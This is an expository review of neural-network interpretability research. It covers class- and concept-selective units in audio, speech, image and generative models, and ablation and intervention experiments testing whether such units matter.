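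Anger and happiness shared units, while disgust, fear, sadness and neutral speech formed another group. This resembles a division by arousal (how excited or calm the speaker is), but only partly, since psychologists usually count fear as high arousal.

### Switching off shared units

To test whether such units matter for classification, Kawamura and colleagues trained a simple classifier on M2D's output, then zeroed the activations of the 22 units that anger and happiness share, about 0.06% of the network. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed little for the others. Zeroing 22 random units had smaller effects, scattered across the emotions.

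This result supports a class-specific role for the units, because the damage affected the two emotions that the selection rule predicted. It does not separate anger from happiness, and the units may carry information about loud or excited speech in general.

The result for music is ambiguous. Classical and jazz share 26 units, and the intact network classified both genres perfectly. Ablating those units improved accuracy on country and pop, whereas ablating 26 random units changed nothing. The researchers suggest that the network misclassified other genres because it relied too heavily on these units. That would mean the units push the classifier towards classical and jazz, but not that the classifier needs them to recognise either genre. When accuracy starts at 100%, the network can also become less confident without its accuracy falling. GTZAN has only 100 clips per genre, so a few changed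 answers may account for the improvement.

### Gender, phones and voices in speech models

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer test in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, because they switched off the units for each of two groups and measured the effect on both. They looked for units specific to gender, pitch and phones, which are individual speech sounds such as "ah". Most of their tests used MelHuBERT, a self-supervised speech transformer.

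They count a unit as active at a given moment if the size of its activation, positive or negative, is in the top 1% of its layer. Network dissection compares a unit's activation with that unit's own activations elsewhere, whereas this rule compares it with other units at the same moment. The search for units specific to women's voices then works as follows:

1. For each phone, list the units that are active in more than 1% of the moments when a woman is saying it.
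2. Keep the units that are on the lists for at least 80% of the phones.
3. Remove the units that also pass this test for men.

Step 2 excludes units that respond to just one or two speech sounds. For the ablation, the researchers used a version of MelHuBERT with further training to identify individual speakers. They removed the selected units' contributions to later layers and recorded the rise in the error rate, in percentage points:

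| Units removed | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to men's voices | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Specific to women's voices | 4.10 | 18.58 |

Each set of units mattered much more for its own group, so general damage to the network cannot explain this pattern. The result applies to whole sets, and a single unit may contribute little. The sets overlap with the units for pitch, more than either overlaps with the units for phones. To find the pitch units, the researchers divided speech into three pitch ranges, with boundaries at about 129 and 180 hertz. Many men's and women's voices fall on different sides of these boundaries.

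Training for speaker identification had also made the network's responses to gender and pitch more distinct, so the effect might be smaller in the original self-supervised network.

In *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to find speaker units without labels. An algorithm sorted moments of speech into three clusters, which roughly separated vowels from consonants. It also sorted recordings into two clusters by i-vector, a statistical summary of a voice. One voice cluster was 97% male and the other 90% female, so the "speaker" units distinguish men from women more than they distinguish one person from another.

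Instead of ablating these units, the researchers kept them and removed the rest, about 70% of the total, in one step. For comparison, they removed equally many units by the usual rule, which keeps those with the largest weights. These are the accuracies for MelHuBERT:

| Task | Full network | Largest weights kept | Selected units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the speaker | 63.96% | 54.08% | 62.96% |
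| Recognise the emotion | 57.52% | 55.92% | 58.67% |
| Recognise what the speaker wants | 72.24% | 67.65% | 82.64% |

The selected units preserved nearly all of the network's ability to identify speakers. But they helped even more with recognising what the speaker wants, which depends mainly on the words, so they seem useful for speech in general. When the researchers removed units gradually, speaker identification fell by 3.8 points if they stopped protecting the units from the speech-sound clusters, and by 2.8 points if they stopped protecting those from the voice clusters.

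The method also finds few units when there are many classes, because it discards every unit that two classes share. It could therefore fail to find units for hundreds of individual speakers even if the network distinguishes them well.

Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023), in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, trained a classifier to predict a property from all of a network's units, then ranked the units by the size of their weights in the classifier. In a network for identifying Arabic dialects, the top 5% of units were enough to recognise gender with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for all units. A random 5% still reached 94.7%, so a high rank does not show that a unit is specialised for the property.

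Dialect information was less widespread. With only the top 20% of units, the classifier recognised the dialect in 52.8% of cases, close to the 55.6% it reached with the full set. With a random 20% of units, it reached 34.0%. In another network, trained to recognise speakers, about 40% of the units for voice identity were also units for gender.

These tests removed units from the classifier's input but left the speech network unchanged, so they do not necessarily show how the network uses the information, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

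### Clusters and directions in sound classifiers

Ranking units one by one may miss information about a class that is spread over several of them. In *Localizing Auditory Concepts in CNNs*, Gautam, Tapaswi and Alluri (2024) therefore studied clusters of units in the convolutional audio encoder of CLAP, the model that matches sounds to text. Using a few thousand clips, they scored each cluster by how much it helps distinguish a class from the others. A high score applies to the cluster as a whole and does not label its individual units.

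*Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks* (Gautam, 2026) used directions in activation space to test whether an audio spectrogram transformer trained on music genres relies on instruments. Adding the direction for "guitar" to the activations made the network more likely to choose "rock-metal", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The direction for "piano", an instrument common to several genres, had no consistent effect. The directions for "guitar" and "rock-metal" were most similar in the early layers, but adding "guitar" had almost no effect there and a clear effect only in later layers. The similarity between two directions was therefore a poor guide to their influence on the network's choice.

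### Emotion units in audio-language models

Large audio-language models accept speech and reply in text. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, used three of them to compare the entropy score with other ways of choosing units. For each emotion, they recorded how often each unit in the language-model part had a positive activation, using only clips that the model had classified correctly. They then selected 0.5% of the units by each of these rules:

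- *Firing rate*: how often the unit fires for the emotion.
- *Entropy*: how unevenly it fires across emotions.
- *Deviation*: how far its rate for the emotion is from its average rate over all emotions.
- *Margin*: how far its highest rate is above its second highest.

Two hypothetical units show why the choice matters. Each fires most often for anger and at a single lower rate for the other four emotions.

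| Unit | Rate for anger | Rate for each other emotion | Entropy | Deviation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.2% | 0.99 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| B | 60% | 40% | 1.59 | 16 points | 20 points |

The entropy rule ranks unit A above unit B, although A hardly ever fires. The deviation and margin rules favor B, whose activity changes much more when the speaker is angry.

Zhao and colleagues set the selected units to zero and tested the models on three collections of emotional speech. Each cell in the table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, first for the emotion used to select the units and then for the other emotions:

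| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Removing random units changed accuracy by at most half a point. The deviation and margin rules found units that mattered mainly for one emotion, but removing the units found by the entropy rule had a noticeable emotion-specific effect only in Audio Flamingo 3. Units with a high firing rate mattered for every emotion or for none.

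The result from Zhao and colleagues shows that low entropy alone is an unreliable sign that a network depends on a unit. It does not overturn the result for anger and happiness in M2D, because Zhao and colleagues describe no filter for inactive units and studied a language model, not an audio encoder.

The units often had the same effect on speech from a dataset that wasn't used to find them, though less reliably for neutral speech. Amplifying the units instead of removing them raised accuracy on the corresponding emotion by two to three points. However, a speaker's words often reveal emotion too, so some of these units may respond to what people say rather than how they say it.

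### Acoustic units that compete with the words

The VoxParadox test separates how a voice sounds from what it says. In one item, a man's voice says the speaker is a woman, and the model has to identify the gender of the voice. The test covers ten attributes, including age, emotion and pitch. In *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to study units in the audio encoder, which processes the sound before the language model receives it.

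Their selection rule needs no labels. For each clip, it compares a unit's highest activation on the recording with its highest activation on random noise of the same length and similar loudness:

$$s_i = \max_t a_i^{\text{speech}}(t) - \max_t a_i^{\text{noise}}(t)$$

The method picks the 50 to 200 units with the highest scores, out of 163,840 in a typical encoder, and multiplies their activations by 12 or 16. The selected units can differ between clips. As controls, the researchers amplified the same number of random units, or every unit in the layer that contained most of the selected units. The table gives average accuracy over the ten attributes.

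| Model | Unchanged | Selected units | Random units | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 13.1% | 38.8% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.6% | 29.0% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 21.2% | 30.9% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

The gains of 25.7, 21.4 and 9.7 points depended on which units the researchers amplified. But random guessing would average 27.5% accuracy, because nine attributes have four possible answers and gender has two. The unchanged models score lower because they usually answer based on the words. An intervention that only made them ignore the words and guess would therefore also raise accuracy, to about the level that Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio reached.

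The wrong answers suggest that more than guessing is involved. In Qwen2.5-Omni, correct answers rose from 7.6% to 29.0%, while answers that matched neither the voice nor the words rose only from 15.5% to 22.9%. Most questions have two answers that match neither, so guessing would have made these about twice as common as correct answers.

The selected units are not specific to any one attribute. Noise lacks both speech sounds and tone of voice, so a unit that responds to a vowel can score as high as one that responds to anger. In Audio Flamingo 3, amplification raised accuracy from 15% to 83% on gender, but only from 13% to 18.5% on pitch. In Kimi-Audio, it reduced accuracy on emotion from 83.5% to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

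## Whether selective units are the important ones

Removing emotion or speaker units from audio models sometimes harmed exactly the expected group and sometimes had almost no effect specific to that group. Researchers had argued about a similar result in image classifiers since 2018, when Morcos, Barrett and colleagues reported in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that units responding mainly to one class are no more important than those responding to many.

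### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted a measure from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activation over its whole map and over all test images of a class, which gives one number per class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these numbers and $\mu_{-max}$ is the average over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

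A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. Here are three invented units in a network that distinguishes ten kinds of scene:

| Unit | Average activation by class | $\mu_{max}$ | $\mu_{-max}$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5 for ski slopes, 4 for each of four other snowy scenes, 0 for the rest | 5 | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| Casino | 0.1 for casinos, 0 for the rest | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
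| Unselective | 3 for every class | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The snow unit could score high in network dissection, since its activations may fall on snow wherever snow appears, but its class selectivity is only moderate because five classes contain snow. The casino unit has perfect class selectivity, although its activations may be too weak to affect later layers. Concept alignment and class selectivity can therefore rank the same units very differently.

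The index also depends on the number of classes. If the network distinguished 365 scenes and the snow unit still responded to only five of them, $\mu_{-max}$ would fall to 0.04 and the selectivity would rise to 0.98. With hundreds of classes, a unit can score high even if it responds to a few classes rather than one.

### The argument from ablation

The argument against focusing on selective units has three premises and a conclusion:

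1. Researchers who study single units favour selective ones, which are easy to interpret.
2. If a network relied on its selective units more than on the others, ablating them would do more damage.
3. Ablating them does not do more damage.
4. Studying selective units may therefore give a misleading picture of how the network works.

To test the third premise, Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. They then compared each unit's increase in loss with its selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which rates the agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1.

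| Network | Task | Correlation of selectivity with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.095 |
| Convolutional, 11 layers | Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | −0.428 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | Selective units no more damaging than others |

The correlation of −0.428 could be misleading because it pools all the layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers, so pooling could produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. When the layers were analyzed separately, the early ones accounted for nearly all of the negative correlation, and the later ones showed no relationship.

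Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also captures a unit's information about several classes, so the finding does not depend on the selectivity index alone. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) report in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that deleting object-selective units from an AlexNet improved its classification.

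Morcos and colleagues also suggested that selectivity might be harmful. Networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels were less robust to ablation than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Batch normalization made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. But it also changes many other things about training, so this does not show that lower selectivity helps.

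Networks with more unique detectors tend to recognise human actions better, which seems to suggest that selective units are important. Morcos and colleagues reply that deeper networks with more units may simply contain more detectors.

Even if all three premises are true, they give limited support to the conclusion. If selective units matter only as much as the others, someone who studies them is still studying parts that the network uses. But it would be a mistake to assume that the other units work in the same way.

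The first premise also conflates interpretability with class selectivity. The snow unit is easy to interpret but only moderately selective for a class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow, and that their results might not apply to selectivity for such features.

### Losses hidden by the average

The third premise is about average performance over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage to performance on each class separately. They ablated units in AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on 365 types of scene.

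One unit in the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for the "waterfall" class, and accuracy also fell for "fountain" and "hot spring".

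Removing a single unit from the network's convolutional layers never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Accuracy on some classes rose slightly, and those classes had no obvious connection to what the removed unit responds to.

Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will look badly affected by chance alone. Each scene class had 200 test images. Suppose an ablation changed one answer in ten, with as many corrections as new mistakes. The worst-affected class would typically lose 6 or 7 percentage points of accuracy, even if the unit had no connection to any class. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, the loss would be about 14 points.

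Chance cannot easily explain losses of 23 or 50 points, though, or why the damaged classes fit the unit so well. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in activation space, obtained by rotating the layer as in the 2017 rotation test. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, ablating real units caused larger losses for particular classes than ablating random directions, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

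Zhou and colleagues then removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect. A class can therefore depend heavily on about ten of the layer's 256 units. Because the researchers chose these units by how much their removal reduced accuracy, the result does not show that the units' labels are accurate.

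As in the earlier study, removing a more selective unit lowered average accuracy less. But it lowered accuracy more for the class most affected by the removal. Concept alignment was also related to this drop, though less strongly.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether they could predict which class depends most on a unit from the unit's responses. They used the conv5 units of five scene networks that differed only in their random starting weights, training a simple classifier on three networks and testing it on the other two. The classifier's predictions were correct for 38.67% of units when it used each unit's IoU with every Broden concept, and for 38.08% when it used the unit's selectivity for every scene class instead. They say that concept alignment did better, but the difference amounts to three units out of 512.

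Both results are far above the 0.3% expected from guessing at random among 365 classes, although always naming the most frequently damaged class would also do somewhat better than random guessing. What a unit responds to is therefore useful evidence about its role. The classifier was still wrong for more than 60% of units, so a label alone often fails to identify the most damaged class.

The two studies' results are compatible, because removing a selective unit has little effect on average accuracy but can seriously reduce accuracy on a few classes. Batch normalization may explain part of the difference in emphasis. Zhou and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet made single units less important to particular classes, and Morcos and colleagues used it in all the convolutional networks whose units they ablated one at a time.

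### Training networks to be less selective

Both studies relied on ablation, which can understate the importance of information that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, cite an experiment by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed unhelpful when units were removed one at a time but beneficial when they were removed in groups.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, looked for such overlap directly. For each unit, they generated an image that activated it strongly while activating the rest of the layer as little as possible. They counted how many other units in the layer had a higher activation for that image. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, selective units had more of these potential substitutes than unselective ones, which could explain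 why losing a selective unit does little harm there.

The pattern did not appear in a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. The count is also a rough guide, because a unit that outputs large numbers for almost any image would qualify as a substitute for many others. The count also doesn't show whether other units compensate when the selective unit is removed.

Leavitt and Morcos raise a further problem. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself, by adding a term to the loss that training minimises:

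$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is selectivity averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Suppose $\alpha = -1$, the classification loss is 1.20 and the average selectivity is 0.35, for a total loss of 1.55. A change that raises the classification loss to 1.25 but lowers selectivity to 0.22 reduces the total to 1.47, so training will favour it.

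The researchers trained each version 20 times from different random starting points. They trained one network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the other two on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Usual selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No clear change |
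| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward had a measurable effect, and the largest ones reduced accuracy to about 25%. Strong rewards also left many units in ResNet20 permanently inactive, but accuracy stayed low even with a non-linear function that prevents this.

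A network might satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved all of their selectivity into combinations. However, it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, where combinations of units could still be highly selective even when single units were not.

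A network can also lower a unit's selectivity index without making the unit any worse at separating the classes. A unit that averages 5 for one class and 0 for the rest has a selectivity of 1. If the network adds 10 to all of the unit's activations, the averages become 15 and 10, and the selectivity drops to 0.2. The next layer can subtract the 10 again. Leavitt and Morcos also calculated the largest share of a unit's top images that came from a single class, which adding a constant cannot change. The penalty lowered this share too, which suggests that such shifts are not the main explanation.

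These experiments are good evidence that networks can classify images well with much less class selectivity than they usually learn, but they don't rule out that an ordinary network uses its selective units. Explaining how a particular network recognises bedrooms requires studying that network, even if another could do it differently.

The penalty's effect also depends on when in training it is applied. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but remained high in the last group of layers.

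Strongly penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training lowered the final accuracy, but the same penalty made little difference if it began after one epoch or later. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that networks need selective units early in training, and that those in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from this phase. But strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made performance much worse. Any strong interference at that stage may be harmful, whether it increases or decreases selectivity.

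They also ablated units in the fully trained networks, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than ablating units in random order in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. The evidence against the importance of selective units is therefore weakest in the late layers, where network dissection finds most of its object detectors in image classifiers.

### What follows for concept detectors

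None of these training experiments measured concept alignment. A penalty on class selectivity could also discourage concept detectors, since a unit that detects stripes but responds to only a few of 200 classes has a high selectivity index. Running network dissection on the penalised networks would show whether they have fewer detectors, but Leavitt and Morcos report no such test.

Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Applying dropout to half of AlexNet's conv5 units during training greatly reduced the number of concept detectors there, but overall accuracy fell by only two points. This suggests a network can recognise scenes fairly well with far fewer detectors, although conv4's units became more important to particular classes, perhaps to compensate.

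Selectivity for simple features may matter more than selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Jumpei Ukita in which ablating units that were highly selective for edges at one angle harmed classification more than ablating less selective units. Edges at a given angle appear in images of many classes, so these units could help identify many classes and still have low class selectivity. The same could be true of the snow unit. A low or negative correlation between class selectivity and importance is therefore weak evidence that concept detectors are unimportant.

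### Claims that an experiment could refute

Part of the disagreement comes from vague claims about what selective units do. In a position paper, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to turn such a claim into one that an experiment could prove wrong:

| Rating | Claim about units selective for a feature | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
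| Very weak | They are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing specific, because "foundation" is too vague |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, such units should exist | Finding none |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating these units should lower accuracy | No drop in accuracy |
| Strong | Ablating units selective for curves should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to the units' selectivity | No drop, or a drop unrelated to selectivity |

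The strong version also includes a competing explanation, that the network may rely on combinations of units instead. If so, removing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single curve units.

By this standard, an IoU score supports only the weak claim, that a unit matching the concept exists. The bed result comes much closer to supporting the strong claim, because the classes harmed were ones in which beds are common. But Zhou and colleagues compared the unit with random directions, which are a weak baseline. A stricter test would ablate a combination of units fitted to "bed", like those in *Net2Vec*, and check whether this harms the bedroom class more than ablating the bed unit does.

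Leavitt and Morcos also warn that an appealing picture or label can make people feel they understand a network before anyone has tested the explanation. They recommend comparing results with a baseline, reporting numbers as well as examples, and checking whether explanations help people. They praise the dissection of image generators because it tested whether changing units changes the features in the generated pictures.

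### Responding and mattering in other models

Two studies from 2026 found a similar gap in newer models. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) examined SARMAE, a transformer that fills in the hidden parts of satellite radar images. Singh and Krishna found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise in such images, and tested whether correcting those units would help the model.

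The researchers ran the model on clean and noisy versions of the same artificial scene, then corrected chosen units in the noisy run by copying in their clean activations. Correcting the 36 speckle units made the reconstruction slightly worse, adding 2.5% to the accuracy lost to noise. Correcting 64 other units in the first feed-forward layer recovered 44.1% of the lost accuracy. When the researchers kept the speckle units at their noisy values during this second correction, 96.5% of the gain remained.

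The 64 units had an advantage because Singh and Krishna chose them by their estimated effect on the reconstruction, although the test used new scenes. These units also came from the layer where corrections helped most, whereas nearly all the speckle units were in later layers. But in a comparison within later layers, with equal numbers of units, choosing by estimated effect still recovered 18.8%, while choosing by selectivity recovered −3.1%. The label "speckle" may be accurate for the 36 units, but it doesn't identify the units that carry the information about the scene.

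In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared human brain recordings with attention heads in language models, rather than with single units. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. People and 17 language models completed sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. For each head, the researchers measured how similar its outputs were across eight patterns and how closely those similarities matched the ones in people's brain signals. They also estimated how much each head contributed to the correct answer.

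The two measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. The researchers then removed heads in the order of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing equally many random heads:

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
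| Best representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Closest match to the brain signals | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The heads in the top row have an advantage because they were ranked by their effect on the answer. It is fairer to compare the brain-matched heads with randomly chosen ones, and removing the brain-matched heads did more damage in 15 of the 17 models. A match with the brain is therefore weak evidence that a head is important. The study used only eight patterns and one average brain signal from the front of the head, so other recordings might identify more important heads.

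Some heads attended to the odd item in a sequence, as people's eyes tended to do. Removing 800 of these heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually brought it below 50%.

Selectivity can be a much better guide to a unit's importance when it is measured by the unit's effects instead of its responses. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) scored units in a language model by their impact and compared the scores for questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with the scores for random text. Switching off the 28 units with the largest difference, about 0.006% of the total, lowered performance by 17.8%. Switching off 28 random units, or the 28 with the highest average impact across all inputs, had almost no effect.

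## What removing and forcing units shows

Most of the experiments in the dispute over class selectivity switched units off. That tests whether a network needs a unit, but not whether switching the unit on can produce an effect, and either can be true without the other.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must respond to instances of the concept, which network dissection measures. Removing or changing the unit must also remove or alter the concept's effect on the network's prediction. This second condition concerns the unit's causal role, or how its activation affects the network's output.

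Units are necessary for an ability if removing them destroys it. They are sufficient if they preserve the ability by themselves, or produce its effect when someone forces them on. Two invented networks show how these can come apart:

| Rule the network follows | Removing A while B fires | Forcing A on while B is silent | Role of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a window if A or B fires | The window stays | A window appears | Sufficient but not necessary |
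| Answer "ski resort" only if A and B both fire | The answer is lost | No effect | Necessary but not sufficient |

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a small set of components is rarely both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because many behaviours depend on information that the network spreads widely and processes through several routes.

Removing anything from a network may do some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare the chosen set $S$ with a random set $R$ of the same size and composition:

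$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

If accuracy is 80% in the full model, 72% without the random set and 40% without the chosen one, the necessity is (72 − 40) / 80, or 0.4. A high value can still mislead, because the set may be necessary for unrelated tasks too. When Li and Subramani removed the attention heads and feed-forward blocks most important to one task, performance on unrelated tasks often fell about as much. The effects of removing sets of single units were much more specific to the task.

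*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) sets a stricter rule for emotion units. Removing the units must lower recognition of the target emotion by at least five percentage points, by more than the average change for the other emotions, and by more than the best matched control does. The units that caption matching labelled in Audio Network Dissection would fail a rule like this, since removing them harmed other sounds slightly more than the target.

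### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues tested whether units were necessary and sufficient for recognizing a scene, using the VGG-16 scene classifier they had dissected in 2020. They removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time, without retraining the network, and ranked them by how much accuracy on "ski resort" fell. They then removed sets of units and measured accuracy on images not used in the ranking.

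| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming the scene, all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The first column of accuracies gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other scenes combined. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. That drop in recognition would account for only 0.15 points of the 0.7-point fall in the last column. The rest would come from other classes, perhaps ones that also involve snow or mountains.

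The 20 units are therefore close to necessary for recognising ski resorts. They are also nearly sufficient within their layer, although they still depend on all the other layers. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

These results weaken one of Freiesleben's arguments. Because removing single units had usually done little harm in earlier experiments, he inferred that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably do little harm too. But if units can substitute for one another, the harm appears only when researchers remove them together.

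The ski resort experiment does not establish that the network uses the labeled concepts to recognize ski resorts, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance and looked up their labels afterwards. The accuracies would be the same if no unit had a label. The evidence about concepts comes from the labels of the four most important units, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Those labels make sense, but a scene network has many units for outdoor things, and it is easy to explain afterwards why a house belongs in a ski resort. A stronger test would start with the labels, for instance by predicting which classes will lose accuracy when every snow unit is removed.

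Comparing all the units in the layer gives better evidence. For each unit, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which it was among the four most important. With four units for each of 365 classes, the counts add up to 1,460, or about three per unit. Units important to more classes had higher IoU scores, meaning they matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if concepts such as snow help the network recognise many scenes.

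Some units were not among the four most important units for any class, so the researchers go too far in concluding that each unit is important to a specific set of classes. Units with higher IoU also tend to be more important, but a high IoU does not guarantee that a particular unit matters.

Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture's pixels make a classifier give the wrong answer. In one attack that changed the answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom", the snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, while the bed, head and sofa units became more active where the picture showed no such things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. Because an attack has to work through units that affect the answer, this result is stronger evidence that these units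 matter to the classifier than that their labels are correct.

### Trees and doors in generated pictures

In an image generator, units activate before the image is produced, so a "tree" unit is one whose activations match the places where trees later appear. Researchers can then choose units by label, change them and count the trees in the resulting images.

Bau and colleagues removed units from a GAN trained to produce pictures of churches. They ranked the 512 units in its fourth layer by their IoU with trees and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is much more direct evidence for the labels than the ski resort result, because the units were chosen for matching trees and removing them made trees disappear. But nearly half of the tree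 area remained, so the 20 units were only partly necessary for producing trees.

A good match does not guarantee that a unit causes what it matches. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, therefore also searched for units by their effect. For a set of units $U$ and a concept $c$, they defined the average causal effect as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

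Here $x_{\text{on}}$ is the picture with the units forced on, $x_{\text{off}}$ is the picture with them set to zero, and $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the concept. If trees cover 30% of the tested area with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25. The researchers divide the effect by the concept's usual coverage to compare rare concepts with common ones.

There are too many sets of 20 units to try them all, so the search gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to change it. The initial weights are proportional to IoU, so the search starts from how well each unit matches the concept. It then adjusts the weights to increase the effect, with a penalty on large weights.

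Whether forcing units on is enough to produce an object depends on the surroundings. In the church generator, Bau and colleagues forced the 20 units that best matched doors to high values at one location at a time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. The same change produced doors of different sizes and styles to suit the building. It also had a larger effect on later layers near buildings than near trees and sky. Later layers evidently combine the door units' activity with information about the surroundings.

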